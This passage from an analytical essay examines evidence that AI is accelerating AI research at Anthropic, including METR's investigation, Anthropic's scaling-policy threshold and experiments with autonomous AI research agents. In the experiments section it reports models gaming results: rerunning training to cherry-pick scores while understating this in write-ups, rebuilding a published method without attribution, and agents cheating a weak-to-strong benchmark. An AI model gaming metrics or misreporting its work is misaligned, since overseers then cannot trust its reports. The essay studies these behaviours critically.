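But this stability depends on M being about 8. The effects nearly cancel when M is close to e², or about 7.4, and Anthropic's later figure of 45 is far higher. The table compares Kwa's results for M = 8 with the results of the same equations for M = 45, keeping the weight of coding at one half. σ is the elasticity of substitution between code and other research work.

| Code and other work are | σ | Uplift if code rises 8-fold | Uplift if code rises 45-fold | Share of time spent coding after the 45-fold rise |
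|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor substitutes | 0.5 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 4% |
| In between | 1 | 2.8 | 6.7 | 50% |
| Good substitutes | 2 | 2.9 | 12.2 | 96% |

So as Anthropic produces more code, we can learn less about its researchers from its code output. A figure for how Anthropic's staff divide their day would narrow the range a great deal, because researchers who spend 4% of their time on code are easy to tell apart from those who spend 96% (last column).

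All of this assumes that a line of code in 2026 is worth as much as one in 2024, which is doubtful because AI may use more lines to do the same job. In a trial that METR ran in 2025, ten developers did some tasks with AI and some without, and wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code with it. Kwa takes 1.83 as a rough central value, and dividing by it reduces an eightfold increase in code to a 4.4-fold increase. If AI also helps less with high-stakes code than with other code, the uplift is only about 1.8 to 2.1.

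People also write code they would never have bothered with before. Kwa's examples from METR include writing a program that maps the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redoing a project's whole statistical method for one sanity check. Some researchers may write more code simply because it has become fun.

On the other hand, the calculation assumes that AI helps only with code. If AI also made other work 1.3 times as productive, an uplift of 2.83 would become 3.22. Kwa's central estimate for coding agents at Anthropic in the second quarter of 2026 is about 2.5. That seems a fair reading of the eightfold figure, but it depends heavily on the weight given to coding, which nobody has measured.

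### From researcher uplift to company-wide progress

If a company's researchers each become twice as productive, its models will not improve twice as fast, because the researchers share a stock of chips that has not doubled.

Ryan Greenblatt has suggested a formula for this, which Kwa quotes:

speed-up of progress = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (growth in compute)^0.45

With compute held fixed, a twofold uplift in researchers' productivity speeds up progress by a factor of 2^0.55, or 1.46. Kwa's uplift of 2.83 speeds it up by a factor of 1.77. To double the pace of progress, researchers would have to be about 3.5 times as productive.

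Anthropic thinks the effect is far weaker. It estimated that doubling overall progress in this way would take roughly ten times the uplift it had observed. If the observed uplift was the fourfold gain its staff reported, they would need to become about 40 times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* is very sceptical of this and guesses that a fivefold uplift would be enough. If the relation between productivity and progress has the same form throughout, the two estimates differ only in its exponent.

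| Estimate | Uplift needed to double progress | Implied exponent | Speed-up from a 2-fold uplift | Speed-up from a 4-fold uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's formula | 3.5 | 0.55 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Redwood Research | 5 | 0.43 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Anthropic | about 40 | 0.19 | 1.1 | 1.3 |

A fourfold uplift could therefore mean that Anthropic's progress has doubled or that it is only 30% faster. Anthropic has not published the method behind its estimate, so outsiders cannot check why its exponent is so low. An exponent of 0.19 would mean that a laboratory with ten times the research labour and the same chips would progress only about one and a half times as fast. This is possible if experiments near full size limit progress, and attempts to measure how well labour replaces compute have not ruled it out.

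Anthropic's own estimates of how much AI speeds up its research rose during the year. In April, the system card for Mythos Preview (the document that describes a model's tests and risks) put the speed-up "well short of" a sustained doubling. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August the company considered its research significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast. A few weeks later, the system card for Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to Zvi, who adds that Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) goes further, calling it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

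Greenblatt's formula also shows why the attribution test is needed. Kwa imagines that over two years a company gets eight times the compute while its researchers become 3.5 times as productive. Progress would then be 5.1 times as fast. But the extra compute alone would have made it about 2.5 times as fast, and AI labour would account for only the remaining factor of two. Anyone who credited the whole speedup to AI building AI would overstate its effect by a factor of more than two.

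### Self-reports and experiments

The fourfold uplift comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 employees on Anthropic's research teams. Anthropic asked how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with what they would have produced without any AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects that the true figure was somewhat lower.

Staff reports call for caution because developers can misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well. METR randomly allowed or barred AI use for each task. The developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster.

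The measured slowdown is out of date, because the developers were using the tools of early 2025, when the best models had time horizons of around an hour, and many had little practice with them. But developers may still misjudge how much AI speeds them up. Those in the study thought their tasks took 0.8 times as long with AI, when they actually took 1.19 times as long, an error of a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff were wrong by the same factor, a reported uplift of 4 would really be 2.7. There is no particular reason to expect the same error from them, since they have far more experience of working with AI, but it gives an idea of how wrong people's honest estimates can be.

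METR repeated the trial with newer tools and published the results in February 2026. Developers who had taken part the first time now seemed to finish tasks about 18% sooner with AI, and new recruits about 4% sooner, though both estimates were uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect. METR considered these figures unreliable because the design requires developers to give up AI on a random half of their tasks, and by then many did not want to. Some refused to join, and between 30% and 50% of those who did join admitted holding back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Those were probably the tasks on which AI would have helped most, so the trial likely underestimated its benefit. Timing the work had also become difficult, because a developer can leave an agent running and do something else.

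The best method for measuring uplift stopped working because people had become unwilling to work without AI. This suggests that they find AI useful, but it doesn't show how useful it is, since people also misjudged that when it made them slower.

In 2026, METR resorted to surveying 349 technical workers, who reported an uplift of around twofold, half of what Anthropic's researchers reported. The difference could be real, because Anthropic's staff had a better model and know how to use it. But they also work for the company that sells it, which may have biased their answers.

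The wording of the question also matters. Suppose an engineer uses AI to build a dashboard in an hour that would have taken a week by hand. The engineer may report a fortyfold uplift, but nobody would have spent a week on that dashboard because it wasn't worth the time. Tom Cunningham calls such projects Cadillac tasks. Anthropic's poll tried to exclude them by asking only about projects that people would have worked on regardless, but some of the company's other examples include them. In April, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic presents this as work that wouldn't have happened otherwise, so it can't have saved anyone four years.

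In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) also found that an earlier staff survey provided little evidence about risk, because of its small sample, its coarse questions, their framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions. METR saw newer polls during its investigation at the company in the autumn.

### What companies could report instead

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research. Five come from experiments, such as tests of AI on research tasks and comparisons between people, AI and mixed teams. Two come from staff surveys, three from day-to-day operations and four from facts about the organisation, such as how many researchers it employs. The paper recommends using the metrics together because each has a different weakness.

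Companies already publish many test results on research ability and misaligned behaviour. The table lists some of the other metrics, alongside the closest equivalent that Anthropic or OpenAI has published in the reports described above.

| Metric | Why it matters | Closest published figure |
|---|---|---|
| Staff views on productivity | A quick check on uplift, though people misjudge it | Anthropic's poll of 130 employees |
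| Use of AI in high-stakes decisions | Bears directly on autonomy | OpenAI says that people set priorities and judge results, without numbers |
| How researchers spend their time | Would help turn code into uplift | OpenAI's breakdown of what its agents do, which leaves out people's time |
| Distribution of compute | Automation should shift compute towards running AI internally | Anthropic's split between safety and other research for one week in July |
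| Attempts by AI to subvert research | Shows how much supervision the agents need | Anthropic's count of blocked actions |
| Number of researchers | Needed to separate AI labour from hiring | None |
| Compute as a share of research spending | A rising share may mean that machines are replacing labour | None |

An outsider would need the missing figures on headcount, compute distribution, the share of spending and time allocation to run the attribution test. Chan and colleagues consider the first three relatively straightforward for a company to track. They consider time allocation only somewhat harder, since it requires time-tracking software and some care over privacy.

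Companies have commercial reasons to keep these records secret. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could collect the more sensitive numbers in confidence and publish only industry totals. A company that does publish can choose a flattering definition or a convenient week. In Anthropic's sample week, about 6% of its research compute went to safety, as did 12% of the compute used for research that AI carried out. According to Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, the company counted work that helped safety and capability equally as capability work, which makes the safety share look smaller. That definition doesn't favor the company, but the figures cover only one week.

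The list omits perplexity, a measure that OpenAI has proposed sharing between developers. It captures how well a model predicts the next piece of text in a collection it did not see in training, and lower is better. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the logarithm of perplexity as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models. Its advantages over benchmarks are that it does not top out at 100% and that a company can keep the same text for years, which suits a test that needs a scale fixed in advance. But it would miss gains from the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining, which were the leading explanation for the bend of 2024.

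Anthropic now plans to let independent evaluators from several organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. This would make the company's claims easier to check, but the evidence might still not be published. METR had extensive access to non-public data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

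## METR's investigation inside Anthropic

Anthropic gave METR access to many of the records that AI companies leave out of their publications. METR's staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their assessment on 5 November. It was the closest look outsiders had taken at whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and whether anything was likely to stop it.

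### What METR could see

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR held about 15 interviews with key staff. Its list of the data it received, which Zvi quotes, includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, compute used in training, spending on AI agents, and the history of Anthropic's gains in training efficiency. METR also saw records of which employees had contributed to which advances, as well as headcount figures, which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published.

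Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive, and the interviews avoided some topics. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR neither requested nor received a chance to try the unreleased models, so it relied on the company's own test scores. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion on that subject.

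METR is funded by donations and took no payment for the work, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member had discussed a job at Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's contribution. Bot Mutiny adds that METR acknowledged a more general pressure, since it might lose future access if it criticises a company's redactions. But in May, METR had said publicly that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion.

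### About twice the old pace

METR's team had not expected to find much acceleration. Improvements get harder to find over time, and much of the progress comes from adding compute, so some other input would have to grow very fast for the overall pace to rise a lot.

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. METR estimated that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

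The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave a figure of 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express lists three of these, known to METR as Models 2, 3 and 4, which finished training between July and October.

These models matter because the acceleration test requires a speed-up that lasts for several releases. In April, when Mythos Preview was the main evidence, breaking the trend line at Opus 4.5 gave a speed-up of 1.86. If a single lucky jump had produced that figure, it would have fallen as later models were added, but METR's estimate half a year later was almost the same. This makes a lasting speed-up more likely than it looked in the spring.

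The size of the change is much less certain than the interval suggests. Brinsa explains that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about the distribution of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. At 1.1, Anthropic would be making 13 months of progress in 12, which would barely count as acceleration.

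Including models from all developers brought the estimate down to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations: Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. The first would make the later rise look steeper than it was. METR also warns that Anthropic may have improved unusually slowly between 2023 and 2025, in which case part of the speed-up would be a return to normal. That fits Epoch AI's public scores, which show Anthropic catching up with the leaders but no clear acceleration in the best score from any company.

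Based on benchmarks and other evidence, most of the team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. Some members disagreed. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. This range is a judgement, unlike the narrower interval for AECI.

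The public version of Anthropic's August risk report put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said that this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. From numbers in the private version, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Outsiders without access to the private report could not have known how close the company was to a factor of two.

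METR's estimate could also be too low. Some growth rates had recently risen further, and AECI has at times risen more slowly than the models' real-world effects. However, the index favours tasks with easily checked answers, and Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. Anthropic probably passes the acceleration test for such easily checked tasks, but METR's investigation covered no other company, and Google DeepMind had reported no significant speed-up a few weeks earlier.

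### From acceleration to attribution

METR argued that AI caused most of the acceleration. It first considered the most obvious alternative, faster growth in training compute, and was confident that this was not the cause. Anthropic was using more compute than before, but compute had been growing all along, so the old trend already included the effect of that growth. Compute could have caused the acceleration only if it had started growing faster.

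This makes the remaining acceleration harder to explain. Suppose half of Anthropic's earlier progress came from additional compute and half from better software. If compute keeps contributing at its old rate, the rate of software progress has to triple for the overall rate to double. If compute accounted for two-thirds of earlier progress, the rate of software progress has to quadruple.

Other explanations are harder to rule out. Rodriguez argues in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but cannot explain why it has lasted so long. That argument works well for a single breakthrough or dataset, which would bring a jump and then run out, but less well for hiring, because a company can keep expanding its staff faster than before. One researcher METR interviewed said hiring was probably the biggest factor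 in the speed-up. METR had the headcount figures and could weigh this possibility, but the public version omits most of the reasoning behind its judgement.

METR thought that causes other than AI had probably played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025, but that AI's contribution then grew until it accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026. The main cause of the break in the trend may therefore have changed within about a year.

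There was also some direct evidence of what AI does for researchers. According to Brinsa, one researcher said that some experiments had never been run because coding an idea could take a day or two, and that AI's help had led researchers to test many more ideas. This is a plausible way for AI to speed up research, though testing more ideas helps only if enough of them are good and there are chips to test them on.

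The most dramatic number came from informal Slack polls in which Anthropic employees voted with emoji. In October, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. METR treated the answers as very weak evidence because employees had put little effort into them and because one person's productivity doesn't measure the company's rate of progress.

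It is also unclear what "12 times" means. Redwood Research had suggested a strict reading of Anthropic's earlier figure of four, in which the company would be equally happy to give up AI altogether if all its technical employees instead worked four times as fast, including in meetings and when thinking. Few of the people who voted by emoji are likely to have made that comparison.

But if the figure of 12 were right in this strict sense, Greenblatt's formula would imply almost four times faster progress with the same compute, which is above METR's range. The much weaker relation implied by Anthropic's own estimate in the spring would give a speedup of only about 1.6 times. So the polls are compatible with METR's conclusion, but also with many others.

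METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is twice as fast as before, other causes alone would have raised the pace by about a fifth. METR calls this subjective estimate substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the share. METR used a process of elimination to assess the role of compute, and weighed interviews, surveys and unpublished data to assess the rest.

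### The objection about experiment compute

Tadepalli (2026) made the most specific challenge to the 80% figure in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute. But laboratories also need compute to test ideas, and when researchers suddenly produce more ideas, their company has a strong incentive to give them more compute. Tadepalli argues that counting this extra compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

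Greenblatt's formula, with its exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, shows how this can happen. Suppose that AI doubles the effective amount of labour and the company also doubles its research compute, both relative to the old trend:

| What changes | Pace of software progress |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 |
| Only AI labour | 1.46 |
| Only research compute | 1.37 |
| Both | 2.00 |

AI labour alone would have delivered 46% of the speed-up, but removing the AI and keeping the additional chips would lower the pace from 2.00 to 1.37, which removes 63% of the speed-up. The percentages differ because AI labour and chips multiply each other's effect, so there is no single correct way to divide the speed-up between them.

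The attribution test keeps the chips and removes the AI labour, so AI would still narrowly pass in this example. It could fail if research compute had grown more than labour. Tadepalli argues from Anthropic's incentives, and the company has not published how much its research compute grew. His objection shows that ruling out training compute does not rule out other kinds of compute, and gives good reason to treat 80% as the optimistic end of the range for AI's share. AI still probably caused a substantial part of the acceleration.

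### Autonomy and bottlenecks

Anthropic did not pass the autonomy test. Employees told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people. Bot Mutiny reports that METR found AI working entirely by itself could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life" that might lead to such contributions soon. This matches the company's own automation index, which placed none of its research at the fully autonomous level.

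METR also looked for anything that might halt the acceleration over the next 12 months. It considered limits on new algorithms, data, and compute for training and experiments, and saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in any of them. It concluded that there was a significant risk that the acceleration would increase further as the models improve. But its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it was not confident in this part of the assessment.

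Acceleration can lack a bottleneck without being self-sustaining. Whether it is self-sustaining depends on what would happen if human labour and compute stopped growing, and METR was studying a company that was still adding compute. A laboratory might meet no obstacle for a year because it keeps buying chips. To test for self-sustaining acceleration, an investigator would need to estimate how much research effort each further improvement in software takes. METR saw Anthropic's estimates of algorithmic progress, which would help, but the company redacted them.

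METR did not test whether Anthropic's models do most kinds of expert work better than experts, or whether they are transforming anything outside the company. It was even unsure how far the acceleration on well-specified tasks extends to broader, vaguer ones.

### The redactions

Under the agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the text, and METR could disclose that material had been removed and whether a conclusion depended on it. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. It was free to publish its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic cut a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of the bottlenecks and forecasts among the evidence removed. METR said the public would have to rely on its judgement much more than ideal.

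Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, replied on the day of publication. In his post, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check. He defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and that describing exactly what drives the speed-up could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that concern METR.

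The second reason is serious, because if the danger lies in the pace of AI development, publishing ways to speed it up could do harm. But this reason better justifies withholding methods than withholding totals. Totals such as the growth in research compute would let outsiders test Tadepalli's objection without learning how to train a better model. Outsiders also cannot tell which of the two reasons led to a particular cut.

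Anthropic's interests also conflict. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time, in what might be the largest such offering ever, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Investors may welcome the news that its products are improving twice as fast. But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the whole industry to slow down, and the same news gives regulators a reason to act on that call.

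Publishing everything might not have settled the matter. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very unsure how to combine it. But publication would have let other experts debate the interpretation. For now, outsiders have to rely on METR's account of evidence it has seen but may not show. Zvi supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. McCandlish promised that the company would publish its own analysis of its pace within weeks, including where it stands against its scaling policy.

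### The "dramatic acceleration" threshold

That policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets out which safety measures Anthropic intends to have in place as its models become more capable. One of its thresholds concerns the speed of research. As Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the version of July 2026, Anthropic reaches the threshold when two conditions hold:

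1. The company observes or expects overall capabilities to progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research.
2. This is plausibly attributable to AI automating the research, and not to an acceleration in compute or other inputs.

Because the threshold is defined by speed, it covers the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. METR had criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking that possibility. Rodriguez says that by the time Anthropic reaches the threshold, it plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development.

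The week METR published its report, Anthropic said in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the unredacted report, concluded from the public version that the company had already crossed it.

Her reading is reasonable, though the evidence leaves room for doubt. METR's central estimate on AECI is slightly below two, but its overall judgement is "around twice", and the policy also counts acceleration that the company only expects. METR's baseline is fairly demanding because it starts in March 2024, close to the point when progress had already sped up across the field. The second condition requires only a plausible attribution to AI, which is easier to meet than METR's estimate of 80%.

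The doubt comes from two other phrases. "Overall capabilities" covers more than the well-specified tasks METR measured. The exclusion of "compute or other inputs" may rule out part of the speed-up if Tadepalli is right about research compute.

In its companion review, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, even though it thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The concern is that there may be little time to prepare for later models.

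Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's automation figures and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with perhaps nearly full automation by the end of that year. Zvi, who quotes Todd, changed his view only slightly because he had already expected something like METR's result. He was more surprised that so many others had not.

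Both extrapolations go well beyond what METR measured. The AECI scores show one change of pace, and a company that doubled its speed once and then held it steady could have produced much the same scores. Cotra's extrapolation depends on the pace continuing to rise, and the public evidence for that is METR's brief mention that some growth rates had increased again. Todd's starts from Anthropic's automation ratings, which measure who does the work, not how fast it gets done.

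## Experiments on AI doing AI research by itself

Anthropic's automation ratings describe AI working among people, who can step in when something goes wrong. Several groups have instead given an AI system a research problem and let it work alone. These experiments directly address the test of autonomous recursive self-improvement, though none covers all of it.

### What an AI system would have to do alone

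To pass the strict test, an AI system would have to complete six stages without people making the necessary decisions:

1. Choosing the problem. The system decides which weakness to fix or which idea to pursue.
2. Designing the method. It works out a way to do this, including what data and comparisons it needs.
3. Running the experiments. It writes the code, keeps the chips working and collects the results.
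4. Judging the result. It decides whether a gain is real, and when to give up on an approach.
5. Training the successor. It turns what it has learned into a model that is more capable overall.
6. Repeating the loop. The successor does all of this again, and each generation improves on the last.

Small weaknesses add up over a long loop. A system with a 90% chance of getting through each of the first five stages has a 59% chance of completing one round and only a 7% chance of completing five in a row. It can do much better if it notices its failures and tries again, so its success depends heavily on how well it judges its own results.

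Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which supplied the scale for Anthropic's ratings, divides the work into much smaller tasks. But its list describes how people do AI research, and an AI system might not need to do every task on it. For example, it might not need to write a memo summarising its findings for colleagues, whereas the six stages are harder to skip.

### Inventing methods and answering open questions

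Epoch AI tested whether AI could independently come up with something as good as a recent human invention. It chose Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had never seen the SDPO paper, had to invent a post-training technique that would beat a strong existing baseline (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Post-training is the stage after a model's initial training on text. Each model got 3,000 hours of computing on GPUs, the chips that train AI models, and no internet access.

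On a generous reading, Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared scores after similar training times and counted only the improvements that the task allowed, the figure was 15%, and even that seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best scores. If a useless method's scores scatter around the baseline with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about one and a half points above it. The transcripts show that both models recognised this problem and went ahead anyway. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. A system that reports its own work like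 this can't yet be trusted to decide whether its successor is an improvement.

While Epoch AI was finishing the study, developers released newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without acknowledging where its method came from. Fable 5.1 started to implement SDPO but gave up after several bad results. Neither model matched the original, and Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch AI gave it the paper's text. So the agents had trouble making an idea work, not only thinking of one.

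SDPO is a hard comparison because Epoch AI chose an idea that had succeeded. Many of human researchers' ideas also fail, and an average project might not have reached 15% either. But a system that has to improve itself without help needs some successes like SDPO.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) sets a less tightly defined task. In a "shadow evaluation", an agent receives the central question of an unpublished research paper, and the researchers who wrote that paper grade the agent's answer as if they were reviewing for a leading conference. One question was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tabular data no longer resemble the data it was built for. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on running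 AI models, a separate allowance of GPU time and full access to the web.

The original researchers gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had started well, with hypotheses much like the researchers' own early ideas, but they tested these on small or hand-picked datasets and dropped them at the first bad result. On the second question, the agent had rejected six approaches within 14 hours. It had 110 hours left but never resumed the search, and wrote a paper arguing that no solution could be found. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original study, called this inference a "proof by example" fallacy.

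AI reviewers repeatedly told the agents that their drafts weren't good enough. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

The agents were much better at engineering. They debugged rented GPUs and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. People stepped in only to repair a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. Unlike the models in Epoch AI's test, these agents did not try to inflate their results, and they dropped their more marketable claims when the evidence went against them.

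A second attempt at the tables question, with GPT-5.6 Sol running in OpenAI's own agent software, failed in much the same way. But two questions are too few to estimate a success rate, since an agent that succeeded half the time would still fail both a quarter of the time. The graders also knew that AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. Still, the graders' complaints were specific, and the AI reviewers made many of the same ones, so bias is unlikely to explain the rejections.

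### Problems with a score to optimise

Agents have done far better when a program could score each attempt. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) described an experiment on whether a weak model can usefully train a stronger one. The question matters for safety because people may one day have to supervise AI that is more capable than they are. The score was the share of the performance gap that the training recovered:

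gap recovered = (strong model's score after weak training − weak model's score) ÷ (strong model's best possible score − weak model's score)

Suppose the weak model answers 60% of questions correctly and the strong one could reach 80%. If the strong model gets to 70% after learning from the weak one, the training has recovered half the gap.

Two human researchers spent seven days on the problem and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on it for five more days, sharing their findings on a forum, and recovered 97%. The agents worked a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000. The humans worked far fewer hours, but a company can easily buy more agent hours at $22 each.

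The agents' best method also worked on new tasks, recovering 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. But it produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production systems. Some agents also cheated. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it had the strong model pick that answer and ignored the weak teacher. Anthropic's researchers caught and disqualified these entries.

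*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an August follow-up by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, covered ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery. Teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on one behaviour at a time for up to 48 hours. Each method was limited to training a small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. The score was the geometric mean of the improvements on several benchmarks, so a method scored zero if it failed to improve even one of them. The agents found methods that reduced each of the ten behaviours, both on the tests they were optimising for and on tests they had not seen. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

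The human comparison is weaker than it first looks. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, against an average of 20% for six safety researchers. But according to Anthropic's summary of the study, the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal. The 28 researchers who took part had up to eight hours to write down an idea and never saw how it performed. For three of the seven behaviours they worked on, no human idea scored above zero, and a second attempt might have fixed that. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 methods, which raises the score for the same reason that picking the best of many checkpoints does.

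Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. Surprisingly, the two groups did about equally well. For this kind of problem, people seem to contribute little beyond choosing the goal and the tests.

Anthropic has also tested several generations of models on a smaller task, in which each model must make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible without breaking it. According to Anthropic, the average speed-up rose from about 3-fold with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52-fold with Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. The speed-up depends on how inefficient the original code is, so the company warns against reading it as a gain in real training speed. The comparison between models is still fair because they all start from the same code.

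Results are less impressive when agents have to improve a model's abilities. In PostTrainBench, an agent has a fixed amount of time to take a small language model that has had only its initial training and improve its scores on several tests. *AI R&D Automation* reports a score of 25–28% for the best agents, which used Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, compared with 51% for versions that developers had already trained by hand. These results date from the spring, so newer models may well do better. Lack of persistence was one obstacle, and Kirgis and colleagues point out that the benchmark's organisers had to tell GPT-5.5 to carry on each time it stopped early.

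### Choosing the next step

Anthropic's comparison of next steps comes closer than a fixed score or a finished paper to isolating the judgement that research needs from hour to hour. Claude's win rate against researchers rose from 51% to 64%, but only at moments when the researchers had taken a wrong turn.

Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been a good one, and the AI judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Together, the two results give a rough idea of how a model would do over a whole project. If p is the share of moments at which the researcher goes wrong, the judge would prefer the model's suggestion 64% × p + 20% × (1 − p) of the time, which reaches 50% only when p is about two-thirds. So the models may be useful for second opinions when a project is in trouble, but the results don't suggest that they could replace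 the researcher. The test is also limited because the judge knew how the session ended but couldn't see where the model's suggestion would have led.

### Papers written for peer review

Some agents have written papers good enough for human reviewers to accept. The best-known is The AI Scientist, built by a team that included Jeff Clune and researchers at Sakana AI. It generates ideas, searches the literature, writes and runs code, and produces a complete manuscript. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at a major machine-learning conference in 2025. Reviewers knew that some submissions came from AI, but not which ones. One paper's average score of 6.33 was high enough for acceptance, and the team then withdrew it as planned.

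The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, so three typical papers would have had a 97% chance of at least one acceptance, and at least two would usually have been accepted. The AI Scientist's three papers did worse, even though people had picked its most promising work at each stage. The team's own reviewers thought none of the three was good enough for the main conference, which accepted 32% of submissions.

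In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) tried four times to generate a paper with a chain of six AI agents. Three attempts failed while the agents were carrying out or evaluating the research. The fourth led to a paper that passed review at Agents4Science, an experimental venue that required an AI system as first author.

Peer review is also a noisy measure. Kirgis and colleagues cite two years in which the NeurIPS conference had separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second review. Since agents can produce papers cheaply, a developer could submit dozens and announce only the acceptances. Lu and colleagues avoided this problem by reporting all three results.

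### The stages covered so far

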